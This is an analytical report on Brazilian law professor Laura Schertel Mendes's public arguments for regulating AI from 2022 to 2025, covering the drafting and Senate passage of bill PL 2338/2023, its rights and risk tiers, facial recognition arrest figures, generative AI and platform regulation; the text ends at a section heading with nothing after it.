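# Laura Schertel Mendes's public arguments for regulating AI in Brazil, 2022 to 2025

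## Mendes, the AI bill and the record of what she said

Laura Schertel Mendes is a Brazilian law professor who works on data protection and technology regulation. In 2022 she was rapporteur, the member who drafts and presents the report, of a commission of jurists that the president of Brazil's Senate had created to draft rules for artificial intelligence. The commission's draft became Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill). The Senate approved a heavily revised version in December 2024. Mendes argued publicly for a law of this kind from the commission's first meeting until at least mid-2025.

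She teaches at the University of Brasília and at IDP, the Brazilian Institute for Development, Education and Research. Stanford HAI's short biography, *Laura Schertel Mendes*, also lists a doctorate from the Humboldt University in Berlin, the directorship of IDP's centre for internet, law and society, and a seat on Brazil's National Data Protection and Privacy Council. By October 2023 she also chaired the digital law commission of the Brazilian bar's federal council and had joined a working group on AI at the Forum on Information & Democracy, an international body. She listed these posts at a Senate hearing, transcribed in the Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

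### How the commission wrote the draft

Mendes described the commission's work on 1 December 2022, when she presented its final report by video link. According to the minutes, the Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco created the commission on 17 February 2022. He asked it to prepare a substitute text (a full replacement draft) for three AI bills already before Congress.

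Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the 18-member commission. At the first meeting, on 30 March 2022, he named its members, among them Bruno Bioni, founding director of Data Privacy Brasil; Danilo Doneda, a data protection scholar; and Miriam Wimmer, who also represented the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. He remarked that Brazil had more or less got past its hesitation over whether to regulate AI (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022), so the commission's job was to work out how. Ana Frazão, another member, expected agreement on principles but disagreement on how to put them into practice.

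In public hearings in April and May, the commission heard more than 50 experts on nine themes, from the object of regulation to bias and discrimination. It also received more than 100 written submissions from companies, government bodies, academics, civil society groups and individuals. A two-day international seminar followed in June. Most of the speakers were lawyers or policy specialists, but the Senado Federal's *Ata da 8ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the programme for 9 June and IBM's Christina Montgomery on the programme for 10 June.

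On 18 May the members decided to split into five working groups, each of which proposed chapters of the draft. One group took concepts and principles, another took rights and governance rules, and a third took risk grading and algorithmic impact assessment. The other two handled innovation and oversight. An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of the harms an AI system may cause and how its makers or users will reduce them. The original deadline was 120 days from the first meeting, and Pacheco granted 120 more in June.

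Cueva put the finished report to a vote on 1 December and nobody objected. Mendes told her colleagues that they had reached the text unanimously, which she thought none of them had expected, and that the report was "not mine" but collective. The agreement was among the jurists whom the Senate had asked for a draft, and it did not extend to everyone they had heard. Commission member Fabrício da Mota Alves told senators in October 2023 that the text did not include every interest and point of view. Thiago Sombra, another member, said that it still needed support from business and that Brazilian startups did not yet understand well how it would affect them. Juliano Maranhão recalled that the commission had discussed rules to promote investment and then left them out.

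### The bill it was meant to replace

The most advanced of the three older bills was PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, had passed it in September 2021 under an urgency procedure. Cueva described its contents when he opened the June seminar, as recorded in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). PL 21/2020 set out broad principles, gave priority to self-regulation and left oversight spread among existing public bodies. Unlike the European Union's proposal at the time, it banned no uses of AI and did not define in advance which uses counted as high risk. Its supporters reasoned that later rules for each sector would keep up better with the technology.

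Critics answered that the principles were too vague to settle an actual case, and Cueva thought the criticism had merit. He called the liability rule perhaps the most disputed part of the text, because it made compensation depend mainly on fault and took no account of consumer law. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, 2024) likewise describes a large group of scholars, lawyers and civil society organisations who thought minimal state intervention and self-regulation insufficient. Rafael Zanatta is affiliated with Data Privacy Brasil, Bioni's organisation, so this account comes from people close to the commission's side of the argument.

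Maranhão reported in October 2023 that defenders of PL 21/2020 found the commission's text too detailed and feared that its governance rules would hold back investment. Mota Alves disliked the contest between the two texts. He said the commission had worked from Bismarck's text and improved it. That describes the procedure fairly, but the commission also changed the substance by adding much of what PL 21/2020 had deliberately left out, including outright bans and a list of high-risk uses.

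### Rights, graded risk and governance duties

Mendes said the draft rested on three pillars: rights for people affected by AI systems, classification of those systems by risk, and governance duties for the companies that supply or use them.

The draft defined an AI system as a computer system with some degree of autonomy that infers how to reach a given set of objectives. Under this definition, the system uses data from people or machines, applies machine learning or methods based on logic and knowledge representation, and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The definition did not mention generated text or images, and Mendes later wanted the bill to address generative AI explicitly.

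A supplier is anyone who develops a system, or commissions one, to put it on the market or use it in a service under their own name. An operator is anyone who uses the system in their own activity, except for private, non-professional purposes. If a software firm builds a program that sorts job applications and a bank uses it to hire, the firm is the supplier and the bank is the operator. Mendes explained that the commission had avoided the word "user", which is common in foreign texts, because Brazilians would take it to mean the consumer.

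The rights, such as a right to an explanation, apply to anyone a system affects, whatever the system's level of risk. Lawyers call this rights-based regulation, which gives people claims they can enforce before an authority or a court. The draft combined it with risk-based regulation, under which more dangerous uses face heavier rules.

The draft had two main risk categories. It banned uses of excessive risk, of which there were only three in 2022: subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves or behave dangerously, systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities to the same effect, and universal scoring of citizens by the state based on their behaviour or personality. It did not ban real-time biometric identification for public security, such as facial recognition, but required a separate federal law before it could be used.

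High-risk uses, including recruitment, credit assessment, medical diagnosis, the administration of justice and border control, stayed legal under stricter duties. Mendes said that the list was not merely illustrative, because the commission wanted companies to know whether those duties applied to them. Before putting a system on the market, a supplier would check whether its purpose was on the list. A public authority could update the list later.

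The draft applied some governance duties, mainly on transparency, to every system. It also required documentation, automatic logging, reliability tests and measures against discriminatory bias in data for high-risk systems. State bodies had further obligations, including public consultation before they used such a system. Most of these were ex ante rules, which a company or public body had to satisfy before the system went into use. The draft also had ex post controls, which applied once the system was running, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

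When Mendes returned to the Senate in October 2023, she covered the same material but discussed governance duties together with risk and gave oversight its own heading, with a central authority coordinating each sector's regulators. The 2022 draft had already provided for a central authority, chosen by the executive, so she had mostly changed the emphasis, though she now needed to explain and defend oversight.

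### From the draft to the Senate vote

The commission had arranged to hand its report to Pacheco on 6 December 2022. In 2023 he introduced the draft as a bill, without waiting for the Senate to rewrite PL 21/2020. The bill's stated aims were to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable AI systems (Pacheco, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). A temporary Senate committee on AI was created on 15 August 2023, according to the report by its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes. The next day the Senate joined the bill to the older ones so that senators would consider them together (procedural history in Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023).

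In December 2023 Senator Marcos Pontes put forward a version of the jurists' text without the chapters on rights and governance and without algorithmic impact assessments. Mendes and Kira (2023), in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, called it a setback and hoped Gomes would produce a better one. Gomes read out a new version on 4 July 2024, but on 9 July the committee postponed its decision after Senator Marcos Rogério requested a delay. Work on the text resumed in late November. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, reported resistance from the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta.

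The committee approved Gomes's substitute text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December, with four senators recorded as voting against it. The Senate shelved PL 21/2020 the same day. It sent the approved bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

Senators had by then filed amendments numbered up to 244, and the text they passed was no longer the draft that Mendes had presented. In their July 2025 newspaper article *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) counted four substitute texts and described a true metamorphosis. One visible change concerned oversight. The draft had let the executive choose an authority, whereas the Senate text made the ANPD the coordinator of the SIA, a proposed national system of AI governance that brings together the sector regulators. The three also wanted Cade, Brazil's competition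 authority, to have a stronger role in the SIA.

### Her public statements

| Date | Occasion | Form | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2022 | First meeting of the commission, Senate | Speech as rapporteur | Benefits and risks of AI; premises for regulating it |
| 9 June 2022 | International seminar, Senate | Opening remarks; co-moderator of a panel | Brazilian inequality and racism as conditions a law must consider |
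| 10 June 2022 | International seminar, Senate | Co-moderator | Panel on data protection |
| 1 December 2022 | Final meeting on the report, Senate | Presentation as rapporteur | Method and contents of the draft |
| 17 October 2023 | Public hearing, Senate | Statement as former rapporteur | Reasons for the bill; elections and disinformation |
| 21 December 2023 | *Internet Policy Review* | Article with Beatriz Kira | The bill compared with the EU's AI Act; generative AI |
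| July 2025 | *Folha de S.Paulo* | Article with Bruno Bioni and Virgilio Almeida | A Brazilian model of regulation |

The table has nothing from 2024, the year the Senate rewrote and passed the bill, and no press interviews or pieces for JOTA, a Brazilian legal news site. That doesn't mean she was silent, but her immediate reaction to the December 2024 vote is missing, so this report relies on the July 2025 article for her view of the Senate's text.

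In all of these statements from December 2022 onwards, Mendes was presenting or defending a text she had helped write. Her account of the commission's intentions therefore carries considerable weight, but her judgement of the text's quality needs more checking, which the setting did not always provide. All five speakers at the October 2023 hearing were former members of the commission, there to discuss their own report. Gomes complained at that hearing that critics had sent him general warnings and no proposals for changing particular points. This may reflect how the critics had organised themselves as much as the merits of the draft.

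Her connection to the bill was not always clear to readers either. In the body of their article, Mendes and Kira credit the draft to a commission of legal experts without mentioning that Mendes was its rapporteur. A note in the *Folha* article identifies her as the rapporteur, but the article's text says the commission was created in 2023 instead of 2022.

Both articles are joint positions, and neither shows who wrote which sentence. Kira is a legal scholar at the University of Sussex. Bioni had sat on the commission with Mendes and also teaches at IDP. Almeida, a former government secretary for information technology policy, came from outside the commission. The only statements in this record that Mendes made alone are from the Senate, so a claim that appears only in one of the articles belongs to her and her co-authors together.

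## Why she says AI needs a law: discrimination, error and the right to contest decisions

Mendes made her fullest case for regulating AI on 17 October 2023, when she had ten minutes to speak to the Senate's temporary committee on AI. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she drew on how AI systems learn to argue for what a law should give the people they affect. Her two main examples were a recruitment tool at Amazon and the use of facial recognition by Brazilian police.

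### From flawed data to a right of correction

Mendes told the senators that AI systems run on data people produce, which is often wrong or biased. She said Amazon was so used to hiring men for certain jobs that its system could hardly have avoided discriminating against women. She considered this lesson especially important in a country with structural racism, where AI must not make existing discrimination worse. The Amazon case is a good example of how bias passes from data to results, but it is weaker support for a Brazilian law, since Amazon dropped the experimental tool without one.

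Mendes then argued that people design and operate these systems at every stage, so the systems fail as people do. But some of their failures are unlike ours. Nine days later, Marcela Mattiuzzo, speaking for Ibrac, a Brazilian institute that studies competition, consumer affairs and international trade, gave the committee an example. Between 1999 and 2009, the number of people who drowned after falling into swimming pools followed almost the same curve as the number of films with Nicolas Cage (Senado Federal, *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2023). A person can easily see that this is a coincidence, but a system that looks for patterns may treat it as information. If it uses such a pattern to decide who gets a service, it can exclude people on grounds that nobody thought to check.

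Automation also repeats mistakes, as Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussels, said at the commission's June 2022 seminar, whose minutes the Senado Federal published. Both points support Mendes's case for a right of correction, even without her comparison to human fallibility.

Mendes concluded that the law must provide ways to correct errors, because errors can do people immense harm. She also concluded that people must be able to understand the criteria a system uses to assess them, and that a person or company, not the system itself, must always answer for what the system does.

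These errors justify a new law only if existing law leaves them uncorrected, and Mendes did not go through what existing law covers. Patrícia Peck, president of the iStart institute for digital ethics, told the 26 October hearing that Brazil's data protection law already deals with discriminatory uses of data. She still wanted an AI law, but one confined to essentials. Mendes may have thought her audience already agreed that a law was needed. Fabrício da Mota Alves, who spoke straight after her, said that nobody was still seriously debating whether to regulate AI.

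### What the 90% figure measures

Mendes called facial recognition a dramatic example. She said surveys showed that 90% of the people arrested through facial monitoring in Brazil were Black, and credited Pablo Nunes, a political scientist at CESeC, a research centre on security and citizenship.

The figure dates from 2019. Nunes told Brasil de Fato that the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of security researchers, had no official data, so it gathered cases from the press and police forces' channels. It found 151 arrests in four states. Bahia accounted for 51.7% of them and Rio de Janeiro for 37.1%, with the rest in Santa Catarina and Paraíba. Published accounts disagree on whether the count began in March or June, but all give October as the end.

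The percentage covers only 42 of the 151 arrests, because the researchers could record race only where the source stated it or showed the person's face, according to The Rio Times' *Under growing criticism, facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil*. Of those 42 people, 38 were Black. The race of the other 109 is unknown, so the share among all 151 could in principle be anywhere between 25% and 97%, though neither extreme is likely. But press photographs and police announcements are not a random sample, and more than half of the arrests took place in Bahia, where Black people make up a much larger part of the population than in Brazil as a whole.

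Black people were 66.7% of Brazil's prisoners in the same year, according to Fonte Segura's *As prisões no Brasil* (2021). The known facial recognition arrests therefore look skewed even compared with the prison population.

These figures don't show how often the cameras were wrong. If police load a system with the faces of 100 wanted people, 90 of them Black, and it finds every one without a mistake, 90% of the arrests are of Black people and the error rate is zero. To compare errors by race, researchers would need to know how many people of each group the cameras scanned and how many of those the system wrongly matched. Nothing in Nunes's own account supports the Rio Times's description of the 151 people as arrested "without reason". He said the disparity arose because the technology speeds up a justice system that has long punished Black people more than white people. He also objected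 to police using it for drug dealing and petty robbery, which made up nearly half of the cases.

Mendes's figure thus supports her point about inequality much better than her point about error. There is other evidence of error, but most of it is patchy. At a 2019 street festival in Feira de Santana, in Bahia, cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts. According to a calculation in a Brasil de Fato opinion piece, over 96% of these alerts led to no police action. Some of those may have been correct matches that officers failed to follow up, and the numbers are not broken down by race. The Rio Times also cites Gender Shades, a 2018 project in which the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. The worst system was right for 99.7% of lighter-skinned men and 65.3% of darker-skinned women. That gap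 is striking, but telling men from women is a different task from matching a passer-by to a list of fugitives.

Mendes's figure was four years old when she spoke. Nunes's group had since raised its count for 2019 to 184 arrests, still more than 90% of them of Black people, and had found 509 arrests between 2019 and 2022 (Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* reports both numbers). Nunes said the real total was much higher than his group could track.

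*Ainda sem regulação, estados prendem centenas de pessoas utilizando reconhecimento facial* (2024), a press report on the website of the law firm Demarest, found that the states it covered gave no error rates for facial recognition. Sergipe reported eight detentions and left out two people it had wrongly arrested. CESeC later identified 24 cases between 2019 and April 2025 in which it says the technology failed, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). These cases show that the errors Mendes feared do happen, but without the number of scans or stops, they can't show how common the errors are.

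The use of facial recognition has spread in the meantime. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a survey by CESeC with Brazil's federal public defenders (DPU), counted 337 active projects in public security. In a presentation for the Chamber of Deputies, *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, Nunes put the number of facial recognition projects at 442 and said that studies from 2025 still found racial bias despite technical progress.

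Police also have a case for the technology. *Facial Recognition*, a study on the journal site of the Goiás state public security department, reports that officers using it caught fugitives at 309 times the rate of traditional stops, though it also calls for improvements to the technology and its databases. Wrongful stops could still be a serious problem even with a high capture rate, so the finding doesn't answer Mendes, but it explains why a ban would meet resistance.

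### What the draft offered instead of a ban

At the June 2022 seminar, Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, urged the commission to prohibit biometric surveillance of citizens. The commission instead required a separate federal law before such surveillance could be used, so its draft left the rules for Mendes's gravest example to another statute. Taken literally, the draft would have stopped police from using live facial recognition until Congress passed that law.

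When she presented the draft in December 2022, she said that its bans on harmful subliminal techniques and on exploiting vulnerable groups covered practices similar to those Brazil's consumer code already forbade, so there was perhaps little new in them (Senado Federal). The ban on social scoring by the state was more distinctive. The draft also listed high-risk uses, a tier below the banned ones. Besides those already mentioned, such as recruitment and medical diagnosis, the list covered critical infrastructure, education, essential services, criminal investigation, biometric identification and autonomous vehicles that could endanger people.

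The rights provided most of the remedy. Credit scoring, which Mendes gave as an example of a riskier use, shows how they would work. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of a score from a program that a software firm supplied.

| Right in the 2022 draft | Limit on the right | What the borrower could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Information | None beyond being affected | Notice in advance that an AI system is involved |
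| Explanation | None beyond being affected | The criteria behind the score |
| Contestation | The decision has legal effects or a significant impact | A challenge to the refusal |
| Human participation | Depends on context and the state of the technology | A person's involvement in the decision |
| Non-discrimination | Covers illegal or abusive bias, direct or indirect | Correction of a score that marks down a protected group |
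| Privacy and data protection | As existing law provides | Limits on the personal data used |

None of this entitles the borrower to the loan. If the score is accurate and the bank's criteria are lawful, the refusal stands, but the borrower has learned the reasons and had a chance to dispute them. An explanation of one person's score may also fail to reveal discrimination. A borrower who learns that her postcode lowered her score can't tell from this whether the program gives Black applicants lower scores in general. Finding out requires comparing results across many applicants.

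The draft gave that work to the companies. Because credit assessment was on the high-risk list, the firm and the bank would have to meet duties on documentation, logging, testing and biased data. They would also need technical measures to make the system's results explainable, and an inclusive team to design the system. The individual rights depend on these duties more than Mendes's speeches suggest. Without logs or explainable results, the bank would have little to show a borrower who asked for reasons.

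If the borrower suffered damage from a high-risk or banned system, liability under the draft would be strict, so the victim would have to show the harm and its cause, but not that anyone had been careless. The software firm and the bank would each be liable for their part in the damage. For all other systems, the draft presumed fault, and the company would have to prove that it was not to blame. These rules matter because an outsider can rarely see what went wrong inside a program.

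In consumer cases, which would normally include a bank loan, the draft kept the consumer code's own liability rule. Liability under that rule is strict and joint, so a consumer can claim the full amount from either company. Mendes said PL 21/2020 had also preserved the rule. Six months earlier, Cueva had described that bill as taking no account of consumer law, so the two disagreed about what it did.

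### Whether the rights grow with the risk

In December 2022, Mendes set out the rule that the rights applied at every level of risk, and Ibrac objected to it in October 2023. Mattiuzzo accepted risk-based regulation and agreed that facial recognition trained mostly on white men had failed Black people. But she argued that the bill was inconsistent because it varied duties with risk while giving people the same rights for every system, with no guidance on how to adapt them.

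The objection is partly right. As the table shows, the right to contest a decision already had a threshold, which depended on the effect on the person instead of the system's category. Someone merely annoyed by a film recommendation could not have contested it. The right to human participation was also flexible. But the right to an explanation had no such limit. It covered decisions, recommendations and predictions by any system that affected someone, so a company running a harmless product could reasonably ask how much it had to explain.

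By July 2025 the emphasis had moved to risk. Bioni and colleagues, including Mendes, wrote that under the Senate's text both rights and duties increased with the risk of a particular use. In their example, a system that automates irrigation and fertiliser on a farm would need neither explainability nor an algorithmic impact assessment, while one that decides who gets welfare benefits would face much stronger requirements.

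This is a real change, but a smaller one than the two statements suggest. The 2022 draft had already limited technical measures for explainability to high-risk systems, so the irrigation firm would not have had that duty anyway. There would also have been hardly any decisions to contest on the farm. The change mainly affects the right to an explanation for uses that are riskier than irrigation but less risky than welfare. One example is an online shop that uses AI to set a different price for each customer, assuming this use is not on the high-risk list. Under the rule Mendes described in 2022, a customer could ask how the system had arrived at the price. If rights grow with risk, that customer may get a weaker explanation or none.

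The new position also comes close to what Ibrac had asked for. It is harder to tell whether Mendes changed her mind, because in 2022 she was describing her own commission's draft, while in 2025 she and two co-authors were describing a text that senators had rewritten. She had already softened her wording at the October 2023 hearing, before Ibrac spoke. There she said the bill combined a rights-based model with a risk-based one, and did not repeat that the rights applied at every level.

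According to the article, the Senate in December 2024 kept enforceable rights, graded levels of risk, and impact assessments for the more dangerous uses. The article does not discuss the liability rule, the list of banned uses or the right to contest a decision, so it does not show whether those parts survived in the form Mendes had defended.

### Loss of control over advanced AI

Mendes stresses harms to identifiable people, such as a woman passed over by a hiring system or a man arrested on a camera's evidence. She also worries about elections and disinformation. She says much less about catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of very capable AI systems.

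She had heard that argument on 9 June 2022, when Stuart Russell spoke on a panel she moderated with Danilo Doneda. The Senate's record of his talk is a rough simultaneous interpretation, but his main argument is clear. He said that it is practically impossible to specify an AI system's objectives completely in the real world, and that a powerful system with a mistaken objective is exactly how humans would lose control of the future. He also said that algorithms should never be allowed to kill people. Other parts of his talk were closer to the commission's concerns, including his support for telling people when they are dealing with a machine.

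Mendes did not respond to him in that session. Doneda introduced and thanked him, and Cueva, who was running late, went straight on to the next panel. Mendes had replied to Hildebrandt earlier, singling out the detail on high-risk systems, the care needed with liability and the need for human oversight to be effective.

The draft reflects little of Russell's larger worry. He had criticised definitions of AI that start from fixed objectives, yet the commission's definition described a system that works out how to reach "a given set of objectives". None of the three bans concerned weapons. Juliano Maranhão explained in December 2022 that the commission had deliberately concentrated on relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people affected, and had left issues such as employment and the environment for later. That choice also largely explains why the draft does not address advanced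 AI.

Some of the draft's duties, such as reliability tests and human oversight, could still help against both biased scores and systems that escape their operators' control. But Mendes mainly argues that systems will fail and that the law must let people correct the failures afterwards. Russell is concerned with failures that leave nobody able to correct anything, and a right to contest decisions does not protect against those.

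The July 2025 article puts "existential risks" in quotation marks. It recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other technology executives had warned the US Congress about such risks two years earlier and asked for extensive regulation, before the industry changed its position under the Trump administration. The article uses the episode as evidence about the companies' motives and does not address whether the warnings were correct.

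## Generative AI, disinformation and the power of technology companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the commission of jurists approved its report the next morning (Senado Federal, 2022). The draft was therefore written when lawmakers worried mainly about systems that score, sort and identify people. Its definition of AI left out generated content, and its list of high-risk purposes suits a program that screens job applications better than a model that thousands of companies adapt to their own purposes.

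### Disinformation and the 2024 elections

When Mendes spoke to the Senate committee in October 2023, she raised generative AI before discussing Amazon or facial recognition. According to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), she said that people were only starting to notice the risks of generative AI. She mentioned the spread of disinformation, "hegemony of information", the data that models learn from, and the errors that all users of these systems had seen. She said all this could harm democracies as well as individuals. She ended by asking senators to look for ways to deal with disinformation and voter manipulation before the 2024 municipal elections.

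Her working group at the Forum on Information & Democracy, with members from civil society and academia, dealt with the same subject.

Mendes did not explain what she meant by hegemony. Silvana Bahia, who co-directs Olabi, a Brazilian organisation that works to widen access to technology, developed a similar idea in August 2026 before Congress's advisory council on the media. She said Brazilians used to argue about who controlled the press, and then the platforms, and now also need to ask who controls the answers. People now ask AI systems which doctor to see or how to read a law, where they once compared several websites (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2026).

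The bill's individual rights do little about this kind of harm. A voter who hears a faked recording of a candidate has no decision to contest or score to correct. The person who made the recording may also have no connection with the company that supplied the model. Mendes asked for "paths" to address the problem but proposed no particular rule.

Thiago Sombra was more specific at the same hearing, suggesting watermarks and labels. He took the idea from the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who had spoken at a conference that Mendes and Bioni helped organise. But Sombra wanted the marks mainly to show where one developer's role ended and another's began, so that the law could divide liability between them. Voters need a simpler notice telling them that a recording is fake, and forgers have a strong incentive to omit it.

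Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, acted before Congress did. Its Resolution 23.732/2024 bans deepfakes in campaigns, requires labels on AI-generated content and restricts political bots, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's *Q&A with Natalia Paiva*. The resolution met much of Mendes's most urgent request without an AI law, though only for elections. The court's rules applied again in 2026, after Congress had postponed its vote on the AI bill until after the elections (Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026)).

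### What Mendes and Kira wanted added

In December 2023, Mendes and Kira hoped that the next version of the bill would include rules for generative AI. They wanted more transparency for deployers, whom the bill calls operators, and for data subjects, the people whose personal data a system uses. If a clinic builds a chatbot on another company's model, it can't judge the risk to its patients unless the supplier tells it how the model was made and where it fails, and the patients can't object to a use of their data that they don't know about.

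They also asked for measures to ensure that data management reduces discrimination during model training. This matters more for general models than for a single company's recruitment tool, because every operator who builds on a biased model inherits the bias and few can retrain it.

Mendes and Kira were vaguer about synthetic media, meaning text, images, sound or video made by AI. They called for discussion of disinformation, harmful uses of language models and how AI interacts with content moderation. They did not say whether the law should require labels, ban certain uses or make platforms remove the material.

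Their argument about recommendation systems, which choose the posts and videos each user sees, was much sharper. The EU had left social media companies' recommendation systems off the list of high-risk uses in its AI Act, on the grounds that its Digital Services Act (DSA) already covered the systemic risks of platforms. Brazil had no such law, and its bill on platform transparency and accountability, PL 2630/2020, had stalled. Copying the EU's list would therefore leave a gap in Brazil that the DSA filled in the EU.

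That reasoning holds whatever one thinks of the DSA, but it leaves senators to choose between adding duties for recommendation systems to the AI bill and reviving PL 2630/2020. Mendes and Kira wanted progress on both and did not say which provisions belonged in which law.

### What the Senate passed, and what came after

The Senate brought generative AI into the bill. Its definition of an AI system now includes those that generate content, according to *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a set of slides from the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house. The text also defines "systemic risk" as the potential harm from a general-purpose and generative system with a significant impact on fundamental rights. In *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), Data Privacy Brasil quotes that definition, argues that the Senate's tools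 against disinformation are too weak, and asks for compulsory labelling of AI-altered content, audits and public programmes in digital literacy. This is Bioni's organisation, so the criticism comes from supporters of the bill.

The Senate backed down on recommendation systems. An earlier version of the bill had classed the AI systems of internet services such as Google and Facebook as high risk, but senators dropped the clause before the vote, after intense lobbying by the large technology companies (Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana*). This left in place the gap that Mendes and Kira had pointed out a year earlier.

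Some rights in the Senate text apply at every level of risk and, as worded, would cover a social media feed. The article, which Data Privacy Brasil reproduces, gives people the right to information about their interactions with AI, to protection of their privacy and personal data, and to protection against unlawful discrimination. It does not include the right to an explanation, so a user could learn that an automated system had arranged her feed, but this article would not entitle her to know why it kept showing her a particular rumour.

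The companies' case reaches the public mostly through their opponents. In late November 2024, Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, two researchers who belong to a group that campaigns on communication rights, wrote in Brasil de Fato that technology companies were telling senators and the government that AI rules hold back innovation and the businesses that depend on it. They dismissed this argument as an old one. Platforms also opposed duties concerning the content their systems recommend.

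The dropped clause had a weakness, however. If "internet services" meant every website or app that ranks content, a small online forum would have had the same high-risk duties as Facebook. The DSA avoids this by applying its heaviest duties only to very large platforms and search engines. Senators could have narrowed the clause in the same way instead of deleting it.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, was partly unconstitutional. In most cases, Article 19 had made a platform liable for a user's post only if the platform disobeyed a court order to remove it. Paiva told the Inter-American Dialogue that the ruling had made platforms more accountable in every context, and called Brazil's model "judicially led".

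Congress has passed a narrower law, ECA Digital, to protect children online. It gives platforms duties of diligence and was due to take effect in March 2026. A bill on digital markets, PL 4675/2025, borrows from the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and speakers at a debate in the lower house have asked for changes to it (Câmara dos Deputados' *Debatedores pedem mudanças em projeto que regula mercados digitais*). The court's ruling gives platforms more reason to remove illegal posts. Mendes and Kira were also concerned with how platforms select what people see, and in early 2026 Congress was still debating bills to regulate platforms more generally.

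### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Mendes and Kira ended their article by arguing that Brazil had to decide what level of risk from new technologies it would accept, and that it should not leave such decisions exclusively to companies. As evidence, they cited the recent dispute at OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

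They linked the dispute to disagreements over AI safety. The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, so the affair is weak evidence about safety. It is better evidence about who makes the decisions, because a few directors, and then the employees and investors who resisted them, settled the leadership of one of the world's most important AI companies in less than a week without any public authority taking part.

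The word "exclusively" matters because the commission's own draft left much to companies. Sombra told senators that it followed a model of co-regulation, in which the law sets rights and limits and firms work out much of the rest. His main example was the algorithmic impact assessment, which he described as the company's own judgement of the system it planned to release. Lawmakers and developers therefore share the decision about acceptable risk under the bill. Lawmakers choose the bans and the high-risk list, while a developer makes the first estimate of how dangerous its product is. How much this limits corporate power depends on whether a regulator has the staff and access to check that estimate.

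In July 2025, Bioni and colleagues, including Mendes, returned to Altman, contrasting his 2025 testimony to the US Congress with his earlier call for regulation, which had included a government agency to license AI models worldwide. (They dated the later hearing to "last month", but the *Washington Post* report they link to is from 8 May.) The comparison gives lawmakers a good reason not to rely on companies' stated support for regulation, which in this case lasted about two years. It is less useful for judging whether a particular rule is good, since opportunistic executives can still be right about its costs.

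### From corporate risk to national dependence

Mendes and Kira had worried that companies would decide which dangers the public must accept. By 2025, Bioni and colleagues had added that Brazil might end up supplying data and natural resources to foreign companies and importing systems unsuited to its conditions. They compared this with the extractive economies of earlier periods. They cited faulty facial recognition in the state of Goiás as an example. That case shows that a system performed badly there, but not that a Brazilian system would have done better.

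Juliano Maranhão had made the economic side of this case at the October 2023 hearing. He said foundation models, large general models that other developers adapt, had changed the structure of the AI market. Companies had previously built specialised systems independently of one another. Now some firms supplied computing power, expert teams and prepared data, others built or adapted the large models, and the rest only applied them. A large model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

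Maranhão asked where in this market Brazil wanted to be. He thought Brazil could lead in models for Portuguese and perhaps do well in Spanish too. But neither PL 21/2020 nor the jurists' bill had specific rules to remove obstacles to investment. He suggested more flexible public purchasing of AI, money from the national science and technology fund for computing and data centres, and easier cooperation between universities and industry. His institute runs a forum for companies and public bodies that use AI heavily, so he was close to the people who would benefit. His description of the market was still sound, and it showed a limit in Mendes's case at the time, because a law can make a foreign model safer for Brazilians without reducing Brazil's dependence on it.

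The 2025 article went some way towards Maranhão's position. It asked the Chamber of Deputies to improve the bill in five areas.

| Proposal | What it could do |
|---|---|
| "Data spaces" with common rules and technical standards | Let hospitals, companies or public bodies share data for training AI |
| A stronger role for Cade in the SIA | Bring the competition authority in against monopolistic practices |
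| Funds for digital literacy and for licensing protected works | Help people judge AI content, and give developers lawful access to books, news and images |
| Support for research on open systems and public-interest projects | Give universities and small firms technology they can reuse |
| Compulsory periodic review of the national AI plan | Keep public investment in step with the technology |

Bioni and colleagues make five proposals, and only the one on Cade's role is aimed directly at dominant companies. None of the five covers computing capacity, although they criticised Goiás's AI law for not clearly reserving it for Brazilian industry or universities. This omission matters because shared data is of limited use to a university that can't afford to train a model on it.

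### What became of the five proposals

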